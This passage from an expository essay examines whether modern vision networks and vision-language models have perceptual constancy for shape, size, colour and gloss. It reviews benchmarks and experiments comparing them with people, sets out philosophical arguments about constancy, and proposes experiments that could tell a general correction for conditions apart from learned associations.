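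Those rotations seem to have given it a limited skill. It performed very well when the whole picture was turned, but less well when the object turned in depth, which hides some surfaces and exposes others instead of leaving every contour intact. All the networks did worst when the object had turned 90 degrees in depth, and at one such angle the best network classified a tank as a shield.

Abbas and Deny also combined rotation with changes in how large the object appeared. Changing the size alone badly hurt most networks but only slightly hurt the best ones. With both changes, losses ranged from 24.5 to 78.2 points, and a simple formula predicted most of the results:

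p(correct when rotated and resized) ≈ p(correct when rotated) × p(correct when resized)

A network that is right 80 per cent of the time on rotated objects and 90 per cent of the time on resized ones should therefore be right 72 per cent of the time on objects with both changes. If accuracies also multiplied for further changes, a network with 90 per cent accuracy on each of five changes would get only 59 per cent on all five together. Testing one change at a time can therefore overestimate a network's accuracy in ordinary conditions, where several things vary at once.

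The networks did better on real objects. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from videos filmed by people walking round everyday objects. Average accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2 photographs of the same categories, and four networks trained on large datasets, including two CLIP models, scored about the same on both. This fits the idea that large training sets make common viewpoints familiar. However, people walking round a chair rarely film it from below, so the videos may also have contained fewer difficult views.

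### People and models on the same rotated objects

Abbas and Deny judged by eye that people would avoid many of the networks' mistakes. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, using 51 objects on a plain background. Twenty-four people, five vision networks, six VLMs and SigLIP chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

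Half the people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150 milliseconds. A flickering pattern followed, to interrupt further processing. They all then saw the same pictures again without a time limit. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
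| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Vision networks, average of five | 99.6 | 67.1 |

With enough time, people did as well on rotated objects as on upright ones, and only the two Gemini models came close. Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8 per cent on rotated objects, slightly below chance, but any answer outside the two options counted as wrong. All these VLMs date from 2024 or earlier, so the differences between companies may no longer hold.

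The way the pictures were chosen put the networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues used an EfficientNet to find 51 rotated views that it labelled correctly and 45 that it got wrong, and they took the incorrect answer options from its predictions. The other vision networks also did worse on the views EfficientNet got wrong, averaging 54.2 per cent on those and 80.0 per cent on the ones it got right. People without a time limit were almost perfect on both sets, so they still led the networks by nearly 20 points on the views EfficientNet labelled correctly.

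At 40 milliseconds, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups of pictures. It averaged 69.8 per cent, so people were probably worse than the networks on the pictures that EfficientNet had labelled correctly. People therefore need time to look if they are to outperform the networks on rotated objects. Geirhos and colleagues showed their pictures only briefly, so their comparisons may understate the human advantage.

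People may use the extra time to gather more evidence, to pass signals back and forth between brain areas or, when they look for longer, to move their eyes. The vision networks in the study process every picture in the same number of steps, however hard it is. Ollikka and colleagues also found that the networks made mistakes on mostly the same rotated pictures, while people who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds made mistakes on different ones. Networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs looked like matches, while people confused a jellyfish with a lampshade, which has a similar outline.

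The reason for Gemini's success is unclear. A VLM gets the two names along with the picture and might check how well each fits, as people can. Ollikka and colleagues also suggest that its training data may have been different. The objects belonged to familiar, named categories, and one distinctive part can be enough to identify a jellyfish or a violin. A correct label therefore doesn't show that the model worked out the object's shape from an unfamiliar angle.

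### Matching objects that have no name

*Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tests constancy without requiring viewers to name objects. Each trial shows two images of one object from different viewpoints and a third image of another object, and the viewer must pick out the other object. The task covers both requirements of a constancy test, because the viewer must treat two different images as the same object and also distinguish objects that may look alike.

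The researchers assembled more than 2,000 sets of pictures. Some show familiar objects such as chairs and cars, sometimes without surface texture. Others show abstract shapes generated by a program, which no one could identify from memory. More than 500 people completed about 35,000 trials.

To compare versions of the task with different numbers of options, Bonnen and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100:

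score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

People scored 78. The best network, the largest DINOv2 model, scored 44, which means it found the odd one out in about 63 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 33 per cent. CLIP models averaged 29, and masked autoencoders did no better than guessing. A DINOv2 model with about a thirteenth as many weights as the largest scored 32, so scores rose slowly with size.

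The models even had help that people did not. The researchers ran each picture through the network separately and recorded the resulting features. They then trained a simple classifier, on other trials of the same kind, to use the difference between two pictures' features to judge whether they showed the same object. This worked better than measuring the distance between the features directly. People had only six practice trials with feedback.

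CLIP scores low on this benchmark even though it does well on sketches and paintings. Its training may explain both results. Different chairs can fit the same caption, so learning to match pictures to captions does little to teach the network to separate them by exact shape. In some of the benchmark's hardest material, both objects come from the same category, so recognising the category does not help.

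Not every trial requires a grasp of three-dimensional shape, since colour or texture might give the answer in some of the easier ones. People took longer on difficult trials and moved their eyes over the pictures. In earlier studies that Bonnen and colleagues describe, people who saw such pictures for less than a tenth of a second did about as well as vision models, much as they did on the rotated objects.

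### Training on several views of a scene

Two years later, a different kind of training closed the gap. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested VGGT, a transformer that receives several pictures of the same scene at once. It has no built-in geometric rules and learns to predict each camera's position and the distance to the surface at each pixel.

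On the same benchmark and the same type of scale, VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2-Large scored 28.5. This score can't be compared with the 2024 DINOv2 scores because the researchers compared features directly here, without training a classifier.

They did not train VGGT on the odd-one-out task either. Instead, they used the confidence that VGGT attaches to its depth predictions. In simplified form, its training loss for a pixel is

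L = c e − α log c

where e is the error in predicted depth, c is the confidence and α is a constant. High confidence makes an error more costly, while the second term stops the network from simply setting confidence to zero. For a given expected error, the loss is smallest when c = α/e, so halving the expected error doubles the best level of confidence.

Matching a chair's arm across two pictures gives VGGT better information about where the arm is, so its confidence should be higher for two pictures of the same object than for pictures of different objects. The researchers ran VGGT on every pair of pictures in a trial and chose the picture whose pairs had the lowest confidence as the odd one out. In the examples they inspected, attention from a point on one object went to the matching part in the other view.

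The comparison with DINOv2 suggests that much of the necessary information is present before VGGT combines the views. VGGT processes each picture with DINOv2-Large, which Bonnen and colleagues describe as frozen. If it is frozen, features that score 28.5 under a simple comparison contain enough information for later layers to reach 83.0. Some of DINOv2's failure would then come from how researchers compare its features.

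The model's confidence also predicted human accuracy (correlation 0.83), and the layer at which the model settled on the right answer predicted human response time (0.80). Both correlations use averages over groups of trials, which remove much of the variation between single trials. With confidence controlled for, the correlation between layer and response time was only 0.16. Multi-view training does not guarantee human-level performance, since VGGT was the only one of four multi-view models to reach it.

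*Can These Views Be One Scene?* (2026) reports that learned models for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes find geometric support for a single scene even in pictures that are inconsistent with one another. The odd-one-out task can hide this fault, because the model only has to be more confident about the matching pair than about the other pairs. If all three pictures sometimes showed different objects, the model would also have to recognise that none of them matched.

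### Pose and matching points in image features

A network that gives an object the same label when it turns may or may not still represent the object's angle. People usually see both what an object is and which way it faces. *PoseBench* (Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian, 2026) tested whether the features of 31 pretrained networks contain the angle, using 162 rendered views of each of 125 objects.

Given a new picture of an object, they ranked the rendered views by how similar their features were to those of the picture. A good ranking puts views from similar angles first. If the rotation between two views is d degrees, their true similarity is

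s = 1 − d/180

so a view 30 degrees away counts as 0.83 and one 90 degrees away as 0.5. For symmetrical objects, the calculation ignores rotations that leave the object looking the same.

Many kinds of network ranked the views in a way that reflected the object's angle, although few were trained directly on it. Larger models were not always better. On photographs, a DINOv3 model with 21 million weights beat a DINOv2 model with 1.1 billion. The angle was clearest in the middle layers for rendered pictures and in later layers for photographs, which varied more in appearance.

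Rendered pictures from similar angles have similar outlines and pixels, so a network can rank them well while encoding little about three-dimensional shape. The photographs are a harder test because they differ from the renderings in lighting, background and how much of the object is visible. But those differences occur together, so the results don't show how well the networks handle lighting alone.

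Yeasmin and colleagues also adjusted each view's score towards the scores of views from nearby angles. For rendered pictures, this cut the share of top-five results that were more than 90 degrees wrong by 17.8 per cent, so many errors were isolated ones that neighbouring views could correct. For photographs, the adjustment helped in 72 per cent of cases when most of the object was visible but in only 53 per cent when most of it was hidden.

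It is harder to follow one point on a surface as the viewpoint changes. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) matched patches between two views by their features and checked whether the best match showed the same physical point. All the models did worse as the viewpoints moved further apart, and even DINOv2, the best of them, had very low accuracy for large changes. Its features for a chair's arm evidently change a good deal as the chair turns, although the network can still recognise the chair.

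### Questions about size, shape and colour

*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these studies to test models on all three standard constancies with direct questions. It covers 155 VLMs and 236 experiments. The material is mostly photographs and videos, with a few items from classic psychology experiments. The models answered questions about objects seen from different angles, at different distances or under different light.

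Average accuracy was 72.3 per cent for shape, 58.8 for colour and 58.4 for size. Overall accuracy ranged from below 20 per cent for some models to above 90 for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The averages are hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy expected from guessing. On a question with two options, 58 per cent would be only slightly better than chance. Sun and colleagues compared the models with one another but not with people, so it is unclear how far the weaker models were from human performance.

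A tenfold increase in the number of weights was associated with a gain of about 12 points overall, 13 for size constancy and 10 each for colour and shape. Model size accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in size constancy, but only about 10 per cent for colour and 11 per cent for shape. The researchers call this a scaling law, but newer and larger VLMs also tend to have better training data, and the study did not separate the effects of model size and training data.

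Knowledge of familiar objects might also explain some correct answers. Sun and colleagues illustrate the three constancies with a white wall in changing light, a car far away and a round plate seen at an angle. A model that has learned that plates are usually round and cars don't shrink as they drive off could answer such questions without inferring anything from the picture. The researchers themselves ask whether VLMs are invariant to physical changes or have only learned correlations from their training data.

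Controls could separate constancy from reliance on prior knowledge of objects. A test of shape could show an oval plate facing the camera that produces the same ellipse as a tilted round one, with enough of the table visible to tell them apart. A test of size could place a toy car close enough to the camera to fill as much of the picture as a real car further away. Someone who assumed that plates are round and cars are full-sized would get the oval plate and the toy car wrong.

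An experimenter could test colour constancy with photographs of plain sheets of paper, which have no characteristic colour. If white paper in shade and grey paper in sun reflected the same amount of light into the camera, a model would have to use the rest of the scene to identify the white sheet. Adding two sheets of the same paper in different light would reveal a model that always classified the papers as different.

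*OneScene-Bench* (2026) uses a similar idea, showing VLMs two views and asking whether they are consistent with the same scene. The correct answer is no if an object is missing, added or changed, so a model that always treated the scene as unchanged would fail these items.

### Depth readouts from frozen features

Judging an object's size from a picture requires information about its distance. An object that spans a visual angle θ at distance d has a height of roughly d tan θ, so overestimating the distance by 20 per cent makes the object seem 20 per cent too tall. To test whether a network's features contain distance information, researchers can freeze the network and train a small program, called a readout or probe, to predict distance from those features.

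Google's researchers did this with ViT-22B on pictures from self-driving cars, where laser measurements supplied the true distances. They used a simple linear readout and a more complex one with several layers. The table gives the average relative error, which is the size of each error divided by the true distance:

| Network | Linear readout | Complex readout |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 0.222 | 0.121 |
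| ViT-e | 0.204 | 0.112 |
| ViT-22B | 0.166 | 0.095 |

For a surface 20 metres away, an error of 0.222 is about 4.4 metres and an error of 0.166 is about 3.3 metres. ViT-e, with about 4 billion weights, learned from the same images as ViT-22B, so the improvement from ViT-e to ViT-22B is evidence that a larger network makes depth easier to read out. The researchers attribute the improvement from ViT-L to ViT-e to more training data, but ViT-e is also much larger, so that comparison cannot separate the effect of data from the effect of size.

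The complex readout did much better than the linear one on every network, so some information about depth was present in a form that a linear readout could not use. However, a complex readout can also do more of the computation itself, which makes its success weaker evidence about what the network has already computed.

A low error doesn't require a model of three-dimensional space either. Bonnen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that texture, relative size, shading and blur all give clues to depth in a flat picture. Road scenes offer an even simpler one. If a level camera is h metres above a flat road and has a focal length of f pixels, a point on the road that appears y pixels below the horizon is at a distance of

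d = f h / y

With a camera 2 metres up and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 100 pixels below the horizon is 20 metres away, and a point 50 pixels below it is 40 metres away. A readout could therefore get many distances roughly right from the position of each patch, which a vision transformer receives as part of its input. Comparing it with a readout given only positions would show how much the visual features add.

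Even if the features encode distance, the network may not use that information to label a picture. Suppose it has one feature for the presence of wheels and another for distance, and the classifier gives weight only to the wheel feature. A depth readout could still predict distance perfectly from the distance feature, but changing that feature would never change a label.

An experimenter could test whether the network uses the encoded distance by altering its features along the direction that the depth readout uses, leaving everything else the same, and checking whether its answers change. For size constancy, the network would have to judge an object's size rather than just name the object. If it used the encoded distance, increasing that distance without changing a car's size in the picture should make it judge the car to be larger.

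## Whether the gains amount to perceptual constancy

Someone who believes that recent vision networks have acquired perceptual constancies could argue like this:

1. When shape and texture conflict, recent networks follow shape far more often than the networks of the 2010s did.
2. They also go on giving an object the right label while its image varies.
3. A network could do both only by tracking a distal property, such as the object's shape.
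4. These networks therefore have perceptual constancies.

On Schulte's account, a constancy is a state that tracks a distal property through changes in the proximal stimulus, so the conclusion follows if the premises are true. There is good evidence that recent networks use shape more. The evidence that their labels are stable is also good, but only within limits, since most networks make many more mistakes when objects are at unusual angles. The weakest step is the claim that only tracking a distal property could produce these results.

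### Outlines as part of the image

In the cue-conflict tests, "shape" means an outline in a picture, which is part of the proximal stimulus. A network that relied on outlines alone would confuse a tilted coin with an oval disc facing the camera, and treat the tilted coin as different from the same coin seen face on. A network's shape bias could therefore rise only because it has switched from one feature of the proximal stimulus to another.

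People may respond to outlines too. Morales, Bax and Firestone (2021), in *Reply to Linton*, describe an experiment in which people searched for an oval object facing them. Tilted circular objects distracted them more than circular objects seen face on, which the researchers take as evidence that a tilted disc partly shares the look of an oval. Burge and Burge (2022) argue that flaws in the design keep this research from supporting any claim about perspective or the perception of shape. If Morales and colleagues are right, a network's sensitivity to outlines does not count against shape constancy, because people have both. However, cue-conflict tests measure only the sensitivity to outlines.

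A network that has learned to prefer shape to texture may still prefer other clues to shape. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people and networks learned categories of made-up objects. Each category had its own shape and one other clue, such as a patch in a fixed place or a segment of a particular colour. People relied on the shape and could not learn some of the other clues. A ResNet-50 that had already learned to prefer shape to texture relied on the other clues, even when the researchers froze 49 of its 50 layers.

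Bowers and colleagues infer that different training histories do not explain why people rely on shape more than networks do. That is a lot to conclude from this experiment, because the earlier training made texture useless as a clue but may not have discouraged the use of colour or position. The result does show that a preference for shape over texture need not be a general preference for shape.

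Bowers and colleagues also report that people notice when one part of a simple figure moves from above another part to below it, while networks largely ignore such changes, even after training on them. Most of their evidence comes from CNNs. The best networks in the visual-anagram test could tell apart animals made of identical pieces, so this criticism applies less to recent models.

### One word for many images

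The label "teapot" is correct for a tall pot and a squat one, and for a white pot and a brown one, so a network that labels all four correctly gives no evidence that it represents the shape or colour of any of them. A test for constancy also needs an output that changes when the property being tested changes.

Captions train CLIP to match the word "elephant" to drawings, toys and logos as well as to elephants, so the label tracks whatever people call an elephant in a caption, including marks on a flat sheet of paper. This counts against the possible reply that the label tracks a different distal property, such as being a teapot or an elephant.

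A network could also link many views of an object to one word without linking them through the object's shape. For example, given photographs of a chair from 36 directions, 10 degrees apart, it could learn 36 separate outlines and connect each to "chair". Its label would be the same for every photograph, but nothing inside it would represent the outlines as views of a single shape.

Networks have more than enough capacity to learn categories without tracking any distal property. In a 2017 experiment that Bowers and colleagues cite, Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on about a million images of random pixels, each randomly assigned to one of 1,000 categories. The networks learned the assignments, even though images in the same category had nothing in common except the label.

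Networks trained on photographs do more than memorise, since they also label new photographs correctly, but they could do this by interpolating between training examples. If a network has learned how a chair looks from 20 and 30 degrees, a view from 25 degrees will be similar enough to both to get the same label. A large web collection covers most of the common angles. Interpolation would therefore explain why networks with more training pictures usually do better on rotated objects, and why they still do badly at angles that photographers rarely choose. It also fits the pruning experiments, in which removing close matches to the test sketches from CLIP's training data made little difference, but removing all drawings made CLIP do much worse.

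Other results are harder to explain in this way. The features of many networks contain information about which way an object is facing, although the label does not require it. VGGT, which was trained on several views of each scene, matches pictures of unnamed abstract shapes. Its success is much better evidence of shape constancy than a correct label is, but we can infer little from it about classifiers trained on single pictures with labels or captions.

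### Objects that go out of sight

When a ball rolls behind a box, people expect it to come out on the other side, and if it comes out a different colour they may still see it as the same ball. In *Capturing the Objects of Vision with Neural Networks*, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) use examples like these to argue that human vision forms representations of objects that persist after the image is gone. Psychologists call such a representation an object file. It stores information about one object and stays linked to that object while it moves or is hidden.

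Most image classifiers are feedforward networks, in which information passes once from the first layer to the last. Such a network processes each frame of a video separately. When the box hides the ball completely, the pixels contain no trace of the ball, and the network has no record of earlier frames. Peters and Kriegeskorte describe such networks' representations as "tethered" to the input.

This objection counts against what Green calls strong constancy, because a network with no record of the previous moment cannot represent a ball as having stayed round. A network could still show weak constancy on separate pictures. The 2021 review directs the criticism at feedforward CNNs. Some later models, including VGGT, process several pictures together, but matching two views of a visible object is a different task from tracking a hidden one.

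Still images of partly hidden objects can be used to test for perceptual constancy. Peters and Kriegeskorte describe experiments in which people saw a partly covered circle, then judged whether two new shapes were identical. They answered faster when the new shapes were complete circles than when they matched only the visible fragment. An experimenter could check whether a network's features for the covered circle are closer to its features for a whole circle or for the fragment. Both shapes can be compatible with the same pixels, so features closer to those for the whole circle would show that the network's response goes beyond the visible outline.

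### Similar scores and different mechanisms

A network might match people's answers very closely and still work differently. Bowers and colleagues borrow an example from Guest and Martin, in which a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock although the two share no mechanism.

Dujmović and colleagues support the point with an experiment on representational similarity analysis, a common way of comparing networks with brains. The method measures how differently each system responds to the two pictures in every pair from a shared set. The similarity score is high if the pairs that get very different responses in one system also get very different responses in the other. The team added a small patch of pixels to each training photograph and placed it so that its position indicated the photograph's category. The network learned to use the patches. For some arrangements of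 the patches, its similarity score with neurons in a monkey's visual cortex was as high as that of a network trained on ordinary photographs.

The researchers had arranged those patches to match the differences between the monkeys' responses to the categories. Such a match may be rare in natural pictures, so the experiment shows that a high score can be misleading but doesn't show how often this happens.

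Averaging can also hide differences between networks. Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour, uses pictures of objects in many sizes, positions and orientations, then combines the results into one number. Two networks could get the same score even if only one of them responded to rotated objects as the monkeys did. Bowers and colleagues recommend experiments that change one factor at a time, as the tests with rotated objects do. Their argument therefore counts against inferring constancy from a general benchmark, but not against every comparison between networks and people.

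### Learning to judge gloss from pictures

Human perceptual constancies may themselves come from statistics. No one tells an infant how much light a surface reflects, and evolution had no direct access to such facts either. If people can acquire a constancy from regularities in the light that reaches their eyes, then a network's capacity could also be a constancy even if the network learned it from statistics.

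An experiment on gloss, or how shiny a surface looks, shows how this could work. The highlights on a surface depend on its material, its bumps and the surrounding light. People do not separate these causes perfectly and often judge a bumpy surface to be glossier than a flatter one of the same material.

The researchers made 10,000 computer-generated pictures of bumpy surfaces, half of them glossy and half nearly matt, in six kinds of natural lighting. They trained ten PixelVAE networks on the pictures without labels for material or lighting. Each network learned to compress a picture into ten numbers and to predict its pixels from those numbers and the pixels already processed. For comparison, they trained ten ResNets on the same pictures, labelled "glossy" or "matt".

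The PixelVAE's codes grouped the pictures by gloss and by lighting, which the raw pixels did not. The researchers then used gloss labels to train a linear classifier on the codes. It identified glossy surfaces in new pictures with 99.3 per cent accuracy, almost the same as for the label-trained networks. Lighting was much easier to read from the PixelVAE's codes than from those of the label-trained networks.

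Twenty people then rated the gloss of 50 new surfaces. The PixelVAE's estimates accounted for 84% of the variation in the ratings (R² = 0.84), while the label-trained network's accounted for 40%. The surfaces' true reflectance accounted for 73%, so the PixelVAE predicted people's ratings better than the true reflectance did.

In a harder test, the bumps grew deeper over seven pictures while the material and light stayed the same. Someone with perfect gloss constancy would have judged all seven equally glossy. People usually judged the deeper bumps glossier, although in 7 of the 20 sequences they judged the middle pictures glossiest. The PixelVAE correctly predicted the pattern of people's judgments in 18 of the 20 sequences, with a median R² of 0.71. The label-trained network's median was −1.45, worse than predicting the same gloss for every picture. The researchers had picked sequences on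 which the two kinds of network disagreed, so these figures don't measure how well either kind predicts people's judgments in general.

People see a bright spot as a highlight only if it fits the shape of the surface, but the PixelVAE does not seem to have learned this constraint. When the researchers shifted the highlights so that they no longer fitted, the network's gloss estimates did not fall. It seems to have relied on how large, sharp and strong the highlights were. The researchers think it could not learn enough about three-dimensional shape from single still pictures.

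Bowers and colleagues doubt that statistics can be enough, because many scenes could cause the same image. They argue that a visual system therefore needs built-in rules of thumb to recover distal properties, and that networks trained to classify do not acquire these. The gloss experiment shows that a network can learn some useful rules of thumb from pictures without being told which properties exist. It does not refute Bowers and colleagues, because the PixelVAE recovered gloss imperfectly and within a small artificial world. Further copies, trained on more varied surfaces and lighting, made similar predictions.

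The experiment is weaker support for constancy in CLIP or ViT-22B. A network trained to reproduce a picture benefits from encoding its lighting, whereas a network trained only to name the object may do better by ignoring it. The label-trained network judged gloss almost perfectly but shared few of people's errors. Constancy is therefore compatible with a statistical origin, but whether a network acquires it probably depends on its training objective.

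### Constancy as a condition for perception

On Burge's view, a network that had a constancy would count as perceiving. Adams and Maher give two arguments against this.

Adams and Maher first compare vision with shivering. Shivering has the function of indicating that the body is too cold, and it can go wrong if something else sets it off, yet Burge would not call it a representation. They think constancy differs mainly in that the response indicates something outside the body, and they see no reason why distance should matter. The image on the retina is as real as the table that causes it. They also deny that variation in the image makes the difference, because a sphere has the same outline from every direction, yet seeing one surely involves representation as much as seeing a cube does.

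Adams and Maher admit that the sphere is not a decisive example. Its image still changes in size with distance and in shading with the light. A defender of Burge could also say that the capacity to deal with variation is what matters, even if seeing a particular object doesn't require it.

Adams and Maher's second argument is that a system has representations of its own only if it can change its behaviour when it gets things wrong. A window can't respond to being told that it should be shut, so that standard comes from outside the window. Constancy mechanisms regularly make small errors, such as misjudging the size of distant objects, and cannot correct them. A larger system might be able to correct such mistakes. For example, adult vervet monkeys may punish their young for giving an alarm call when there is no predator.

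This condition would exclude a classifier whose weights no longer change, however good its constancies were. During training, errors do lead to corrections, but a separate program makes them, using labels or captions that people supplied. Human constancy mechanisms would also fail the condition if they operated alone. The argument is therefore about what a perceiver needs in addition to constancy, and it leaves open whether a network has constancy.

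Burge takes perceptual constancies as evidence that the visual system's function is to represent the world accurately. Springle (2019) questions this in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, replying that its function may be to guide action, which does not always require an accurate representation. For example, a surveillance system can keep its camera pointed at a moving suspect without identifying what it is following.

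Springle also points to evidence that people's judgements depend on what they are asked. Carlson's 1977 review found that people gave answers close to the projected shape when asked about that, and close to the real shape, or beyond it, when asked what the object was really like. When asked how it looked, they often gave something in between. In a 1902 experiment, Franz Hillebrand found that people had to set two cords further apart with distance to make them look parallel. A vision-language model should therefore be asked separately how large an object looks and how large it is. A model that gave the true size both times would be more accurate than people but less like them.

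Others defend the claim that constancy is necessary. *Constancy and Constitution* draws on Edmund Husserl's philosophy to argue that constancy is a necessary part of what a perception represents. It explains constancy partly by conditional statements about the future, such as that if I walk round this table, I will see its other side. A single-image classifier without such expectations would lack constancy in this sense. Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, defends a different requirement, that a perceptual state must come from a constancy mechanism to be about something distal. Justin Garson objects that this is a restricted version of an older proposal by Fred Dretske and that he finds no argument for the restriction. Schulte replies that Dretske's version has an empirical problem and cannot deal with functions that change over time.

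These disputes affect what would follow from finding or failing to find a constancy in a network, but not how to look for one.

### A pattern of light that stands in for colour

Balthazar argues that a state can track a colour and a pattern of light equally well, and this problem does affect the search. He imagines two surfaces side by side, a white one that reflects all the light that falls on it and a grey one that reflects half. Under 6 units of light they send 6 and 3 units to the eye, and under 3 units they send 3 and 1.5. Both amounts halve, but the white surface still sends twice as much as the grey one.

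A visual system could achieve colour constancy here with a very simple rule, treating the brightest region as white and judging the others in proportion. The white surface would look white in both lights. But its region of the image is also the brightest in both, so a property of the proximal stimulus has stayed constant along with the surface's colour.

Schulte argued that visual states have distal content because the distal property is present every time the visual system responds correctly, while no single proximal pattern is. Balthazar replies that there is a proximal pattern present every time if patterns can include relations between regions. If the rule evolved in evenly lit scenes that contained something white, the white surface and the brightest region were always present together, so nothing in that history would make the visual state about the surface rather than the light.

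Schulte also requires that a state represent the most natural of its usual causes, roughly the one least like an arbitrary list. A surface colour may seem more natural than "being the brightest region". Balthazar replies that colour is relational too, because an electron absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap to a vacant energy level. If colour is instead a disposition to reflect light, many different physical structures can produce it, which makes it look more like a list. Philosophers disagree about whether such properties are natural, so the reply raises a doubt but does not settle the matter.

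Leading models of human colour constancy also rely on relations within the image. Every visual system works from the proximal stimulus, so finding a pattern of pixels that explains a network's answer cannot by itself show that the network lacks constancy. Finding out where the pattern fails to track the distal property is more informative. In Balthazar's example, this happens in uneven light. If the white surface gets 3 units of light and the grey one gets 9, they reflect 3 and 4.5 units, and the rule wrongly classifies the grey surface as white.

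### Tests that would separate the two readings

If constancy can come from statistics and rely on patterns in the image, it differs from having absorbed a dataset in how generally it applies and how it is used. One test is to show a network a familiar object in a condition that it has seen only with other objects. The network should succeed if it has learned to correct for the condition, because the same correction works for every object, but fail if it has learned only how each kind of object looks in each condition. CLIP recognised very few doodles of objects that it had learned only in other styles, which is a reason to doubt that its gains are this general. But a doodle changes how an object is depicted, whereas a direct test of constancy would change the light, distance or angle.

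Suppose an experimenter renders images of cups and chairs in a room whose lamp gives either 10 units of light or 5. The objects reflect different percentages of the light, and a network is trained to estimate the percentage for each object. The training images show cups in both lights but chairs only in bright light. The experimenter then tests the network on chairs in dim light. The rest of the room is visible, so each image contains evidence of the lamp's brightness.

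Suppose a chair that reflects 80 per cent of the light falling on it sends 4 units to the camera in dim light. A network that had learned a general correction for lighting would estimate the light at 5 units and output 4/5, or 80 per cent. But in the training pictures, every chair that sent 4 units was in bright light and reflected 40 per cent, so a network that had learned separate associations for cups and chairs would output 40 per cent.

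| Object, reflecting 80% | Light sent | Answer with a general correction | Answer with separate associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in dim light, as in training | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| Chair in bright light, as in training | 8 | 80% | 80% |
| Chair in dim light, a new combination | 4 | 80% | 40% |

Real answers would probably fall between these extremes. The experimenter could measure the degree of correction as

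k = (answer − 40) / (80 − 40)

so that k is 1 for a full correction and 0 for none. An answer of 70 per cent gives 0.75. Since people fall short of full constancy too, the comparison between cups and chairs matters more than whether either reaches 1. Values of 0.75 for new pictures of cups and 0.70 for chairs would suggest an imperfect correction that applies to both. Values of 0.95 and 0.10 would suggest that the network had learned about cups in dim light and little about dim light in general.

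The network might learn the correction during this training rather than from the web pictures it learned from earlier. The experimenter could check this by giving the same training to a copy of the network that starts with random weights. If the copy transferred the correction to chairs just as well, the result would not show what effect the web pictures had.

Errors provide separate evidence. The experimenter could light one side of the room more strongly and show the same pictures to the network and to people. A network that used the brightest-region rule would make large mistakes whether or not the edge of the shadow was visible. If people and the network both made fewer mistakes when the edge was visible, that would be a more specific resemblance than equal accuracy, but it would not prove that their mechanisms were the same, as the example of the two clocks shows.

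Intervening inside the network would test the mechanism more directly. The gloss researchers did something similar when they shifted the PixelVAE's ten-number code along the direction that separated glossy from matt surfaces and had the network generate new pictures. People judged the pictures glossier or less glossy depending on which way the code moved, so the encoded difference affected what the network produced.

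In the test with chairs, the experimenter would find the direction in the network's features that separates bright rooms from dim ones. For a picture of the 80 per cent chair in dim light, they would shift the features along this direction until the encoded light rose from 5 units to 10, leaving the picture unchanged. If the network uses its estimate of the light to estimate the chair's reflectance, the reflectance estimate should fall from 80 to 40 per cent, because the 4 units reflected by the chair are 40 per cent of 10. A shift of the same size in a random direction should not have this effect. If the estimate stayed at 80 per cent after both shifts, the network would contain information about the lighting but would not be using it to estimate the chair's reflectance.
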